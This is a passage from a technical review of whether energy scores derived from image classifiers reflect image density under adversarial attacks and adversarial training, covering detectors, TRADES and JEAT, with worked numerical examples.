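Beadini and Masi (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models*, measured the marginal energy on standard networks. They ran 40 steps of untargeted PGD at the 8/255 budget on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The attacked images had much lower energies than the clean ones, and the two distributions were almost separate. More steps lowered the energy further, although in their plot of energy against the number of steps, accuracy had already dropped from 84% to 8% at the first setting and to zero at the next. The extra steps can only have made the wrong predictions more extreme, which lowers the marginal energy just as going from (2, 3, 0) to (2, 9, 0) does.

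Beadini and Masi conclude that pictures altered by untargeted attacks are more likely than natural ones under the generative model implicit in the classifier. They used this to build a detector that needs no training and flags any picture whose marginal energy is below a threshold chosen on a validation set. The table gives its results, including for APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

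| Pictures and attack | Attacked pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD at 8/255 | 98.38% | 1.62% |
| CIFAR-10, APGD at 8/255 | 85.45% | 1.19% |
| Imagenette, PGD at 8/255 | 98.24% | 1.37% |
| Imagenette, PGD at 16/255 | 99.60% | 0.00% |

They compare the first row with 92.27% for Feinman and colleagues' kernel density detector and 94.39% for Ma and colleagues' LID detector. Both figures come from a separate review, so the networks and attack settings may not match.

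Other researchers use the same score to detect pictures from a foreign dataset, but they flag high energy instead of low because, as Beadini and Masi note, foreign pictures tend to have higher energy than familiar ones. That kind of detector would pass most PGD pictures as normal. Low marginal energy does not mean that a picture is typical of the training data, since a detector that flags the lowest energies catches pictures that somebody has pushed to an extreme prediction rather than the most typical photographs.

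Beadini and Masi also built an attack to defeat their own detector. It adds the marginal energy to the loss, with a weight λ:

maximise L(x, y) + λ · E(x)

Putting the cross-entropy identity into this gives

maximise E(x, y) + (λ − 1) · E(x)

At λ = 1 the marginal energy drops out, and the attack only lowers the true label's logit. Beadini and Masi used λ = 1.2, which still slightly favours higher marginal energy. The attack still reduced accuracy to zero, slightly more gradually than ordinary PGD (14% then 1% at the first two settings, compared with 8% then 0%). The average energy now stayed about the same however many steps they took, and on Imagenette the energies of attacked and clean pictures largely overlapped.

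An attack doesn't need low marginal energy to succeed. Ordinary PGD lowers marginal energy because of a term in the cross-entropy, and the attack works almost as well when that term is cancelled.

Energy detectors have not resisted attacks better since. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, warn that low-compute scores such as energy may miss attacked inputs that the classifier confidently gets wrong. They attacked an energy detector and three others by including each detector's score in the attack's objective. A second network, trained to check the classifier's answers, did better than all four, but targeted PGD attacks designed to account for it still evaded it 57% of the time on CIFAR-10.

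### The same network under different attacks

PGD is one of many attacks, and its loss explicitly contains the marginal energy. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, ran a range of attacks against one standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on clean test pictures. Most of the attacks had the 8/255 budget, but the Carlini-Wagner attack instead had a limit on the total length of the change.

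| Attack | What it does | Marginal energy | Joint energy of the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Raises the cross-entropy in repeated steps | Much lower | Much higher |
| APGD | Does the same with automatic step sizes | Lower, with a small overlap | Higher |
| PGD on the KL divergence | Moves the predicted probabilities away from those for the clean picture | Lower | Higher for some pictures, lower for others |
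| APGD-DLR | Runs APGD on a ratio of differences between logits | Nearly unchanged or slightly higher | Higher, with some overlap |
| Targeted APGD | Aims for a chosen wrong label | Higher | Higher, with some overlap |
| FAB | Looks for a small change that crosses the boundary | Higher | Overlaps the clean energies |
| Square | Searches at random, without gradients | Overlaps the clean energies | Overlaps the clean energies |
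| Carlini-Wagner | Looks for the smallest change that works | Overlaps the clean energies | Overlaps the clean energies |

The two untargeted versions of APGD make the most useful comparison because they use the same algorithm, budget and network and differ only in their loss. The marginal energy falls when the loss is cross-entropy but hardly changes when it is the ratio of logit differences. Doubling all the logits of a misclassified image raises its cross-entropy but leaves the ratio unchanged, so only the cross-entropy version can increase its loss by inflating the logits. The low energy of PGD images is therefore largely a result of the loss that researchers chose for the attack, and much less a property of adversarial examples in general.

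The errors caused by Square and Carlini-Wagner are the hardest to explain by energy. Mirza and colleagues describe these attacks as very subtle because the marginal energies of the attacked pictures overlap those of clean pictures. Both attacks are still effective. In the PixelDefend experiments, for example, Carlini-Wagner left an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 0% accuracy. The attacks may still raise or lower the energy of individual pictures, even though the two distributions overlap. But somebody who sees only the attacked picture can't measure that change, so its energy is little help in judging whether it is adversarial.

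The opposite case, a fall in marginal energy without an error, occurs under the KL attack. Mirza and colleagues report that the network still labelled about 35% of the pictures correctly, no matter how many steps they ran beyond the first few. Yet the marginal energies shifted down much as they do under PGD. For some pictures the true label's logit had risen, so the attack had made the correct prediction more secure.

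The KL divergence allows this because it is zero at the clean picture and grows as the probabilities move away from their clean values in either direction. If the network gives the true label 99% and one rival 1%, moving to 99.999% and 0.001% raises the divergence from 0 to 0.06. An attack that starts by making the network more confident in the true label can therefore keep increasing the divergence while the label stays correct. So low marginal energy doesn't guarantee an error either.

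*Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to ImageNet and reports the same broad pattern for standard networks. It gives 8/255 as the limit for every attack, including Carlini-Wagner. If that is right, the different kind of limit in the earlier comparison doesn't explain why Carlini-Wagner doesn't change the marginal energy.

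Mirza and colleagues also tried the fast gradient sign method, which maximises the same cross-entropy as PGD but uses the whole budget in one step. It raised the marginal energy. They suggest that this is because a single step only coarsely approximates the maximisation. More specifically, going by the straight-line example, one step may lower the true label's logit without getting far into the later stage, where the wrong label's logit grows. A diffusion-based version of PGD lowered the marginal energy, much as ordinary PGD does.

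The 2025 paper describes the fall in marginal energy under PGD as a decrease in overall confidence, which seems to be the wrong way round. By the identity in *ETran*, a large fall in marginal energy requires a higher top logit. PGD makes the network less confident in the correct label but often more confident overall. In the worked example, the network gives the true label 97.6% on the clean picture and the wrong label 99.9% after the confident attack.

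Jiang and colleagues use the joint energy of the true label as their evidence, and it rises under PGD. This energy reflects the density of a picture together with a label. If the label is "cat" and an attack has made the network classify the picture as a dog, that combined density falls even if the network's density for the picture alone goes up. To show that attacked pictures are improbable regardless of label, one needs the marginal energy, which falls under PGD, rises under FAB and barely changes under Carlini-Wagner.

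When Mirza and colleagues call PGD images more likely than natural ones, they mean more likely under the model. They also accept the earlier finding that attacks move images off the data manifold. The two claims are consistent if the classifier's energy isn't a reliable guide to the density of real images.

The size of the shift gives a reason to doubt that the network's energy reflects how common an image is in the world. On CIFAR-100, three standard networks of different depths all reached an average marginal energy of about −50 under PGD. Every drop of 10 multiplies the density under the network's energy by about 22,000, so a drop of tens of units would make a slightly altered photograph vastly more probable than the original. On CIFAR-10, the energy also fell much less in deeper networks, but how often an image occurs in the world can't depend on a classifier's depth.

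### Nothing in the training fixes the level of the logits

The main objection to reading these energies as densities, which applies to every measurement above, is that adding a number c(x) to all the logits of picture x, as in the first section, lowers both energies by c(x) without changing any prediction. The loss and its gradient with respect to the pixels also stay the same, so PGD finds the same attacked pictures from the same starting points.

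In the worked example, subtracting 10 from each logit of the confidently attacked picture changes its logits from (2, 9, 0) to (−8, −1, −10), while the clean picture's logits stay the same. The network still gives the wrong label a probability of 99.9%, but the attacked picture's marginal energy rises from −9.00 to +1.00. It was about 53 times as dense as the clean picture and is now about 1/400 as dense.

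The underlying mathematics is undisputed. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) uses the shift to prevent overflow when adding large exponentials. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) observes that the ambiguity doesn't matter for classification, which depends only on the softmax probabilities. It does matter for energy, because the shift changes the energy's value. Sustek, Sadhu and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications*, call the shift an extra degree of freedom and state that standard training doesn't optimise p(x).

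Two choices of c(x) show how much freedom this leaves. If c(x) is minus the log of the summed exponentials, the network outputs log-probabilities instead of raw logits, as many programs do in practice. Its marginal energy is then zero for every possible picture, clean, attacked or pure static, and an energy detector has nothing to work with. For the other choice, take any density model q, such as PixelCNN, and set

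c(x) = log q(x) − log Σₖ exp(f(x, k))

The marginal energy is now −log q(x). The classifier makes the same predictions as before, but its "hidden generative model" is now PixelCNN, under which attacked pictures are less likely than clean ones. The same method could give the classifier any other density over pictures without changing its predictions, including one that is higher for house numbers or for attacked pictures.

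In practice nobody adds such shifts, and real networks behave quite consistently. The way they train may explain why. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to a label's logit is the predicted probability of that label, minus 1 if the label is correct, so the derivatives for all the labels add up to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the sum of the last layer's weights over the labels at its random starting value. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks that sum towards zero. The average logit of a picture depends on the sum, so it should usually stay small compared with the logits that training has driven apart.

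If the average logit were exactly zero for every picture, the marginal energy would have a simple form. With K labels,

E(x) = (1/K) Σₖ log p(k | x)

This is the average log-probability of the labels, and it is most negative when the network gives nearly all labels tiny probabilities. It would contain no information about the picture beyond the predicted probabilities. To the extent that real networks come close to this, saying that PGD lowers the marginal energy is another way of saying that it produces extreme predictions.

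*ETran* takes a more favourable view of energy, arguing that softmax confidence is a biased guide to density because it includes the top logit, whereas the marginal energy follows p(x). The derivation holds for the density that the network defines through its own energy, but the softmax formula alone cannot show whether this density resembles that of real pictures. Unfamiliar pictures do tend to have higher energy than familiar ones, which is some evidence in energy's favour. But a network could produce that result just by responding more weakly to objects it has never seen.

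*TriScore* (2026) addresses a related problem in detecting pictures from outside the training distribution. Some classes have larger logits than others on ordinary data even when the evidence for them is no stronger, so the raw energy partly reflects which class a picture belongs to. *TriScore* subtracts each class's average logit before it computes the energy. But the correction is the same for every picture, so it can't remove a shift that varies from picture to picture.

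The objection doesn't change Beadini and Masi's detection rates for the networks as trained, and a score can be useful without being a density. But we can't conclude from those rates that the detected pictures are probable, or that the undetected ones aren't.

### How far joint energy-based training answers the objection

A JEM's second training objective, which compares the marginal energies of real pictures and pictures drawn from the model, does depend on the level of the logits. Adding c(x) to the logits changes this objective by an amount that depends on the difference between the average of c(x) on real pictures and its average on the model's pictures. If training worked perfectly, the marginal energy would equal minus the log density of the data, plus a constant. The constant cancels in any energy gap, so in theory training with this objective fully resolves the objection.

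In practice, the answer depends on the images drawn from the model. Grathwohl and colleagues drew them with 20 noisy downhill steps, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, although the exact procedure calls for about 1.4 at their step size. They acknowledge that such shortcuts bias the sampler but accepted this to make training faster. The resulting images are closer to local minima of the energy than to fair samples from the model's distribution, and training corrects the energy only where these images land.

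For attacks, the energy that matters is within 8/255 of real pictures. Grathwohl and colleagues added noise to the training pictures with a standard deviation equivalent to about 4/255 per channel, so their JEM learns to give low energy to slightly noisy pictures. It is much less certain that JEM learns to give high energy to pictures perturbed in the directions PGD exploits, because its sampler starts from random noise or its own earlier outputs, and nothing makes it visit those pictures.

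Sustek and colleagues found that the energy of generated pictures was not always comparable to that of the training pictures, which unbalances the two halves of the objective and can make training diverge. They developed a more stable version. They also describe an extreme variant that uses no generated pictures, which amounts to assuming that p(x) is zero everywhere except at the training examples. This variant improved classification, but its density objective does not constrain the energy of pictures outside the training set, including attacked ones.

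Grathwohl and colleagues also point out that it can be hard to verify that a model is learning anything at all, because nobody can compute the normalised likelihood. One indirect test is whether the model gives higher density to familiar pictures than to unfamiliar ones. They report the result as an AUC, which is above 50% if the familiar pictures, here from CIFAR-10, tend to score higher.

| Foreign pictures | Glow's density | JEM's density |
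|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 5% | 67% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55% | 67% |
| Faces (CelebA) | 57% | 75% |

JEM avoids Glow's failure on house numbers, so its energy carries some information about the data. But its 67% isn't far above guessing, and a standard classifier's softmax confidence reached 93% on the same test. House numbers differ from animals and vehicles far more obviously than an attacked cat differs from a clean one, so an energy that does poorly on this test is weak evidence about changes of 8/255.

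JEM training made the classifier itself more robust. Under PGD, the JEM was noticeably more accurate than a standard network, although at many attack budgets it was less accurate than the best adversarially trained networks. Grathwohl and colleagues also started from random noise and changed it until the network assigned more than 90% probability to "car". The image still looked like noise when the standard network reached that threshold, but with the JEM, features of cars became visible. Training on density evidently changes what the network responds to, though neither test measures the energy of attacked images.

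They got a further gain in robustness by taking a few steps down the model's own energy before classifying. This is purification with the classifier as its own density model, and it shows why the energy needs separate training. The direction of those steps is

−∇E(x) = Σₖ p(k | x) · ∇f(x, k)

which is an average of the directions that raise each label's logit, weighted by the predicted probabilities. For a picture that the network confidently mislabels, almost all the weight falls on the wrong label. In a standard classifier, a small step towards higher "density" would therefore usually make the error more confident, and it would do so by following the same term that lowers the marginal energy in an untargeted PGD attack.

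## How adversarial training changes the energy of attacked inputs

The loss in ordinary adversarial training has no density term. Training lowers the cross-entropy of attacked images, which equals the joint energy of the image and its true label minus the marginal energy of the image, so any change in either energy is a side effect. Both energies change, and Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that training moves attacked images back to regions of high density.

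### The effect of a single update

Zhu and colleagues followed adversarial training on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs, or passes through the training set, by which time it had converged. They measured how much the attack changed the joint energy while the parameters θ stayed fixed:

E_θ(x′, y) − E_θ(x, y)

They also measured how much the parameter update changed it while the attacked picture x′ stayed fixed:

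E_θnew(x′, y) − E_θ(x′, y)

Throughout training, the attack raised the joint energy and the update lowered it again. The update's effect on the marginal energy fluctuated around zero. CIFAR-100 showed the same patterns.

The form of the cross-entropy explains why the two energies behave differently. Suppose that an update uses one attacked picture and changes only the network's last layer. If the network gives label k the probability pₖ, a small update raises the true label's logit by s(1 − p_y) and lowers every other logit by s·pₖ, where s depends on the step size. The joint energy of the true label therefore always falls. The marginal energy changes by

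s · ( Σₖ pₖ² − p_y )

which can be positive or negative. With two labels and a true label at 20%, the joint energy falls by 0.8s but the marginal energy rises by 0.48s. With the true label at 80%, both energies fall, by 0.2s and 0.12s. So the update tends to raise the marginal energy of pictures that the attack has pushed to a wrong label and lower it for those that are still classified correctly. On CIFAR-10 there are plenty of both, since the network of Mądry and colleagues got 45.8% of attacked test pictures right, and an average near zero is not surprising. Real updates mix many pictures and change every layer, so this calculation explains the signs better than the sizes.

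Mirza and colleagues found that the marginal energies of both clean and attacked training pictures start near zero and fall over the whole training run. The decline continues even for pictures that the network already fits, because larger logits can always reduce their cross-entropy a little more. In one of their adversarially trained networks, clean training pictures had an average marginal energy of −7.57. Such a fall is compatible with the change per update fluctuating around zero, because training on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs with batches of 128 pictures takes nearly 20,000 updates, so a total fall of 5 would average only 0.00025 per update.

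Zhu and colleagues also plotted the joint energy around one real CIFAR-10 picture along two random directions. In a standard network, the surface was steep and the picture's energy was high. After adversarial training, the surface was flatter and lower, but its lowest point was still some distance from the picture. The plot only illustrates the flattening, because it covers one picture and two directions in a 3,072-dimensional space.

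### Gaps in networks trained in different ways

Jiang and colleagues measured the difference in energy between each clean picture and its attacked version. The table lists their results alongside accuracy under PGD. SADAJEM is a faster and more stable kind of JEM. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's predictions for clean and attacked pictures.

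| Network | Mean energy gap | Variance of the gap | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.18 | 3.27 | 0.06% |
| JEM | 5.93 | 7.30 | 7.28% |
| SADAJEM | 2.66 | 3.83 | 43.64% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 1.46 | 0.83 | 55.08% |
| TRADES | 1.01 | 0.45 | 56.10% |

Neither the original table's caption nor the passage introducing it specifies which energy the gaps measure. They are probably gaps in joint energy, because the accompanying plot shows joint energy. Their size and sign can't confirm this, because PGD changes both the joint and marginal energies of a standard network by large amounts, and the marginal gap would also be positive if one subtracted the attacked energy from the clean one.

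If the gaps are in joint energy, a standard network assigns an attacked picture with its true label a density about 26,000 times lower than that of the clean one. For the network trained on PGD attacks, the factor is only 4.3, but it still mislabels 45% of attacked pictures. The JEM's gap is little more than half that of a standard network, yet it has hardly any robustness at this budget. Zhu and colleagues measured a similar robust accuracy of 6.11% when they tested the published JEM themselves.

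Mirza and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for both energies in eight published CIFAR-10 networks, with robust accuracies from 49.25% to 70.69%. As robust accuracy increased, both gaps tended towards zero and varied less from picture to picture. However, four of the networks, including the two most robust, were trained with extra images, either real or generated. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of extra data on the gaps from the effect of robustness.

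Some of this correlation is built into the definitions. The amount by which an attack raises the cross-entropy is exactly

joint energy gap − marginal energy gap

If both gaps are close to zero, the attack has hardly raised the loss. Adversarial training aims for low loss under attack, and a network that achieves this can have small gaps whether or not it has learned anything about density.

Overlapping energy distributions are weaker evidence than small gaps, because a consistent shift can be hard to see in a plot of two wide distributions. Jiang and colleagues describe the energies of clean and attacked pictures under robust classifiers as nearly indistinguishable. But the energies of clean pictures themselves vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 3.25 in the network with the average of −7.57. If an attack raised every energy by 1.46, two bell curves with that spread would still overlap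 by about 82%. This figure is only a rough guide, because the spread is for marginal energies in a different network.

### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training can fail in two ways, and the energy gap behaves differently in each. In robust overfitting, the network keeps improving on attacked training images while its errors on attacked test images start to rise. This happens mostly when training uses a multi-step attack such as PGD.

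Mirza and colleagues divide such a run into three phases. In the first two, clean and attacked training images have similar marginal energies. In the third, the energies diverge as the error on attacked test images rises. In a later paper, Mirza and colleagues (2025) count only two phases, which fits the energy measurements equally well because the energies are similar throughout the first two of the original phases.

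Both papers plot the clean energy minus the attacked energy, so the curve drops when overfitting begins and attacked training images end up with higher marginal energy than clean ones. Untargeted PGD on a standard network instead lowers the energy of the images it attacks.

A likely reason is that an overfitted network is very confident about its training pictures, so the attack often fails to change the label. The attack lowers the true label's logit, but that logit stays the largest, so the marginal energy rises. For example, an attack that changes the logits from (12, 0, 0) to (9, 0, 0) raises the marginal energy by about 3. The picture's density under the network's energy falls by a factor of about 20, yet the network still gives the true label a probability of 99.98%. Results from Mirza and colleagues fit this explanation. When they grouped training pictures by clean energy, the pictures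 with the lowest clean energies showed the largest rise under attack, although the losses of their attacked versions were close to zero.

The rise in marginal energy on these pictures may therefore result from overconfidence rather than cause the errors on test pictures. Mirza and colleagues conclude that keeping clean and attacked energies similar "seems imperative" for avoiding robust overfitting. Their evidence is that the energies diverge at the same time as test error rises, but they measured the energies on training pictures. Methods that penalise the gap directly, such as DER, give a better test of cause and effect.

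The average gap can also be near zero when individual energies change a lot. If an attack raises one picture's marginal energy from −6 to −5 and lowers another's from −3 to −4, the changes cancel and the average gap is zero. In the comparison of published networks, the spread of the gaps also shrank, so cancellation can't explain the whole pattern. The curves of the average gap during training don't rule out cancellation.

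Mirza and colleagues also tested whether high-energy or low-energy training images contribute more to robustness. They adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, used it to rank the training images by marginal energy, and trained new networks from scratch without some of them. Leaving out the 6,500 correctly classified images with the highest energy reduced robust accuracy about as much as leaving out all 3,317 misclassified images. Leaving out the 6,500 with the lowest energy had much less effect. They infer that misclassified images matter for robustness because their energy is high, not because they are misclassified.

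The experiment doesn't fully support that inference, because it took about twice as many correctly classified pictures to produce a similar effect. High marginal energy also means that the largest logit is small, so the network is unsure about these pictures. Of the 3,317 misclassified pictures, 2,724 had energies above the threshold for the high-energy group and none fell in the low-energy group. A simpler reading is that the network learns more about resisting attacks from hard pictures near the decision boundary, and energy is one measure of difficulty.

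### Catastrophic overfitting

Catastrophic overfitting occurs mostly in training with a one-step attack, which takes less compute than PGD. Within a few epochs, accuracy under PGD drops to zero while accuracy under the one-step attack rises. The network correctly classifies the points that one step reaches, but a multi-step attack finds other points within the same perturbation budget that it misclassifies.

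Mirza and colleagues found that once the collapse begins, the marginal energy gap moves in the opposite direction from the one seen in robust overfitting. Most clean training pictures then have much higher marginal energies than their attacked versions. The number of "abnormal adversarial examples", training pictures for which the attack lowered the network's loss instead of raising it, also rises sharply.

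This network shows that low energy on attacked inputs does not mean a defence has succeeded. Under the attacks used in its training, attacked pictures have lower energy than clean ones, and often lower loss too, but the network has no robustness to PGD. The energy gap depends on both the network and the attack, so measuring it with a weak attack can make a collapsed network look robust.

The abnormal examples don't seem to cause the collapse. Mirza and colleagues compared one-step training with a version designed to suppress abnormal examples and found nearly as many in both for most of training. Shortly before the collapse, abnormal examples began to appear among pictures with high energy and high loss. They then added the marginal energy to the attack's objective, as Beadini and Masi had done to evade their detector. With enough weight on this term the network did not collapse, although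 abnormal examples with high energy and high loss still appeared. With less weight it collapsed, even though far fewer abnormal examples had appeared beforehand. They conclude that the underlying problem is a distorted decision boundary, which the abnormal examples help to diagnose.

### TRADES in terms of energy

TRADES trains on clean pictures with the usual cross-entropy and adds a penalty for predictions that change under attack:

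L(x, y) + β · KL( p(·|x) ‖ p(·|x′) )

The attack looks for the x′ that makes the KL divergence largest, like the KL attack in the previous section, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Mirza and colleagues rewrote the penalty with energies. Since log p(k|x) = E(x) − E(x, k), the divergence equals

Σₖ p(k|x) · [ E(x′, k) − E(x, k) ] − [ E(x′) − E(x) ]

The first part is the joint energy gap averaged over the labels, weighted by the network's probabilities for the clean image, and the second is the marginal gap. The rise in cross-entropy under attack has the same form, but with only the true label's joint gap in place of the average. Early in training, the network's predictions are nearly uniform, so TRADES weights all labels about equally. Later, almost all the weight falls on the label the network predicts for the clean image, even if that label is wrong.

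In the experiments, TRADES kept the average marginal gap near zero throughout training. Its error on attacked test images kept falling, while the error of standard adversarial training rose. Mirza and colleagues argue that this happens because TRADES aligns the clean and attacked energies.

The formula on its own doesn't support that explanation. Suppose the clean picture has logits of (5, 1, 0) and the attacked one has (10, 6, 5). The predicted probabilities are identical, so the penalty is zero, but the marginal energy and every joint energy have fallen by 5. The averaged joint gap and the marginal gap cancel in the formula. A network could therefore have a TRADES penalty of zero with an energy gap of any size.

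The gap probably stays small because TRADES aligns the predictions and, as the previous section explained, a picture's average logit tends to stay close to zero, so aligning the predictions also roughly aligns the energies.

### The same picture under a new energy

A parameter update changes the energy that a network assigns to an attacked picture, but it doesn't change the picture. The picture's distance from the manifold, its likelihood under a separate density model such as PixelCNN, and how common it is in the world all stay the same. The changes that Zhu and colleagues observed after each update must therefore be changes in the energy function.

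Adversarial training can change the joint and marginal energies of an attacked picture in opposite directions. Suppose the first label is correct, and the picture's logits are (2, 9, 0) before training and (4, 2, 0) afterwards, so the network now labels it correctly. Its joint energy with the correct label falls from −2 to −4, which looks like a return to high density. Its marginal energy rises from −9.00 to −4.14, which looks like a move to low density. Both changes come from the network, because the picture is the same.

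A lower energy after an update also doesn't necessarily mean a higher density under the network, because the partition function Z changes with the parameters too. If an update lowered the energy of every picture by 2, all the densities would stay the same. The density at a point rises only if the energy there falls relative to the rest of the space, and pictures near the training data aren't enough to measure that.

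JEM training uses pictures drawn from the model in a term intended to raise the marginal energy at points that the network wrongly treats as probable. Ordinary adversarial training has no such term. Zhu and colleagues point out that a JEM looks for pictures with low energy and raises it, whereas adversarial training looks near real pictures for points with high joint energy and lowers it. Both methods can make the energy smoother around the data.

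For each network in their table, Jiang and colleagues compare clean pictures with attacks on that network, so a smaller energy gap for the robust network could come from its different energy function or from the different attacked pictures. Scoring the attacks on each network with the other network would help separate these explanations. If attacks on the standard network already had small gaps under the robust network, the change in the energy function would be enough to explain the result. If only attacks on the robust network did, the location of the attacked pictures would matter too.

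The idea of a return to high density also conflicts with the assumption that attacked pictures lie off the manifold. If they do, lowering their energy makes the network assign more density to places where real pictures don't occur. Mirza and colleagues describe something similar, suggesting that a classifier's energy may partly follow the data, that attacks produce points off the manifold, and that training then has to align the two. Jiang and colleagues themselves write that training on attacked pictures can "shift probability mass away from the clean data manifold". That could make a robust network's density fit real pictures less well, even as its energy gap shrinks.

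### Do robust networks learn density as well?

Adversarial training could still teach a network something about the density of pictures, even if it doesn't change the energy of attacked ones. The best evidence is that robust classifiers can generate pictures. Repeatedly adjusting a random picture to lower its joint energy with the label "ship" produces a recognisable ship. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the joint energy being low and flat around real pictures.

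They tested the explanation by training ordinary classifiers on pictures with random noise instead of attacks. The classifier trained with the strongest noise could generate recognisable cars, birds and ships. At the middle level only the shape of a ship was visible, and at the weakest level the objects were hard to recognise. All three classifiers had almost the same accuracy on clean pictures. Flattening the energy around the data, with or without an attack, seems to give a classifier some information about what each class looks like.

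A network can generate recognisable pictures without having an accurate density. If its density were accurate, pictures drawn from it should have about the same energies as real ones. Jiang and colleagues found much less overlap between the energies of generated and real pictures for adversarially trained networks than for JEMs. The JEMs were therefore better models of the data by this measure, even though they had larger energy gaps between clean and attacked pictures.

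Zhu and colleagues also used a numerical test called score matching, which assesses how well the slope of a network's energy agrees with the slope of the data's log density. It averages

½ ‖∇E‖² − (sum of the second derivatives of E)

over real pictures, and lower values are better.

| Network | Score from the joint energy | Score from the marginal energy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.97 | 23.08 |
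| Adversarially trained | 2.83 | 3.12 |
| JEM | 0.33 | 1.44 |

Adversarial training improved both scores, but flattening the energy can do that on its own. Even though a flat energy contains no information about the data, it scores exactly zero because it has no slope or curvature, and that is better than every network in the table. An energy that matched the data would score minus half the average squared slope of the log density, which is below zero. If real pictures lie close to a thin surface, that slope is steep and the best possible score is far below zero. The improvement from 23.08 to 3.12 therefore brings the marginal energy closer to a flat function, but doesn't show that it is closer to the density of pictures.

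### How stable logits limit the gap

A simple bound shows that small gaps need no density learning. Suppose that, within the attack budget around a picture x, no logit changes by more than c:

|f(x′, k) − f(x, k)| ≤ c for every label k

The joint energy is minus one logit, so it can't change by more than c. For the marginal energy, each exponential in the sum grows by a factor of at most exp(c) and shrinks by a factor of at most exp(−c), and so does the sum:

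exp(−c) · Σₖ exp(f(x, k)) ≤ Σₖ exp(f(x′, k)) ≤ exp(c) · Σₖ exp(f(x, k))

Taking logarithms gives

|E(x′) − E(x)| ≤ c

If the network's outputs are stable around x, both gaps must be small, whether x is a common photograph, an unusual one or pure static. As an extreme example, a classifier that gives every picture the logits (1, 0, 0) has no energy gap under any attack, but it always predicts the same label and its energy contains no information about the picture.

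Adversarial training rewards stable outputs near the training pictures, which can explain small energy gaps between clean and attacked pictures without assuming that the network has learned where real pictures are common. Measuring the same gaps for random noise or pictures from a different dataset would test for a density effect. If the gaps were just as small for those inputs, they would have little to do with the data distribution.

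A small gap doesn't guarantee a correct label either. Suppose the first label is correct and an attack changes the logits from (3, 2.9, 0) to (2.9, 3, 0). The network now predicts the wrong label, but the sum of the exponentials is unchanged, so the marginal energy stays at about −3.67. The joint energy of the correct label rises by only 0.1, much less than the gap for any network that Jiang and colleagues measured.

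Robustness depends on how c compares with the margin, which is the difference between the largest logit and the next largest. In the worst case, an attack lowers the largest logit by c and raises its rival by c, so it cannot change the label if the margin is greater than 2c. For an image with logits (3, 2.9, 0), this means c must be below 0.05, while for one with logits (12, 0, 0), c only has to be below 6. The second image could therefore keep its label despite an energy gap of 5, while the first could be misclassified with a gap of 0.1.

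### The size of the logits

Energy gaps also grow with the scale of the logits. The standard network's gap is 10.18, about seven times the 1.46 gap of the network trained on PGD attacks. Dividing all the standard network's logits by 7 would reduce its gap on the same attacked pictures to about 1.45 but leave its accuracy on them at 0.06%.

Robust networks may well have smaller logits. When a network confidently mislabels an attacked picture, its loss is roughly the wrong label's logit minus the true label's, so doubling the logits about doubles the loss. Such mistakes are common during adversarial training, which limits the benefit of large logits. In standard training, the network soon classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, and larger logits then keep reducing the loss.

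Mirza and colleagues compared a network that showed robust overfitting with one trained with MAIL-AT, a method that gives less weight to training pictures on which the network is already overconfident. The MAIL-AT network did not overfit, and its marginal gaps were closer to zero. Its clean pictures also had higher marginal energies, which for confident predictions means smaller top logits. Part of the reduction in the gap may therefore come from the smaller logits.

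Jiang and colleagues and Mirza and colleagues compare energy gaps across networks in raw units, which don't show how much of the reduction in the gap comes from greater stability under attack and how much comes from smaller logits. Dividing each picture's gap by its clean margin would remove the effect of scale, since multiplying every logit by the same number changes both equally. Scale can't explain the gain in robustness itself, because it doesn't affect the predicted labels. Accuracy under PGD rose from 0.06% to 55.08%, so for many pictures the attack no longer overcomes the margin.

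## Training methods that bring clean and attacked energies together on purpose

If a small energy gap makes a network robust, then training a network to have a small gap should make it more robust than adversarial training alone does. Several groups have built training methods around this idea or a similar one, so we can treat their results as tests of it. A fair test compares two networks whose training differs only in one energy term, and that term must do more than shrink the logits.

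### Treating attacked pictures as real ones

Zhu and colleagues developed Joint Energy Adversarial Training (JEAT) in 2021 after noticing that an attack can succeed without targeting the marginal energy. Raising only the joint energy of the true label reduced a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 0.11%, about as low as an ordinary attack did.

JEAT trains on attacks of this kind. It starts from a random point within the budget, takes one full-sized step in the direction sign(∇E(x, y)), and clips the result to the budget. The network then minimises −log p(x′, y), the negative log of the joint density of the attacked picture x′ and its true label, which splits into two parts:

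−log p(x′, y) = [ E(x′, y) − E(x′) ] + [ E(x′) + log Z ]

The first bracket is the usual cross-entropy and the second is the negative log density of the attacked picture. To deal with log Z, JEAT does what a JEM does: it draws a picture x⁻ from the model and raises its energy. The marginal energy of the attacked picture cancels, and each update reduces

E(x′, y) − E(x⁻)

JEAT's loss does not include the energy of the clean picture, so JEAT never compares clean and attacked energies. It treats attacked pictures as if they were the real data. If attacks produce pictures that don't occur in the world, JEAT learns the density of the wrong set of pictures.

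On CIFAR-10, JEAT correctly labelled 85.16% of clean pictures and 30.55% of pictures attacked with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The published JEM got only 6.11% in the same test. But the network of Mądry and colleagues, trained on PGD attacks with no density term, got 45.8% under 20 steps at the same perturbation limit, with slightly higher clean accuracy. Zhu and colleagues claim state-of-the-art robustness in their abstract, though their results table compares JEAT only with other models that learn a density. An older one of these was slightly more robust (32.19%) but labelled only 45.06% of clean pictures correctly. A different version of the abstract, on a site that reposts papers, gives 62.04% on CIFAR-10, which is hard to reconcile with the 30.55% or with the 28.43% that Jiang and colleagues list for JEAT under AutoAttack.

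The one-step attack may explain some of the shortfall, but probably not all of it, since other one-step methods have come close to PGD training. The effect of the density term is unknown without a run that keeps the attack and drops that term.

### Weighting pictures by their energy

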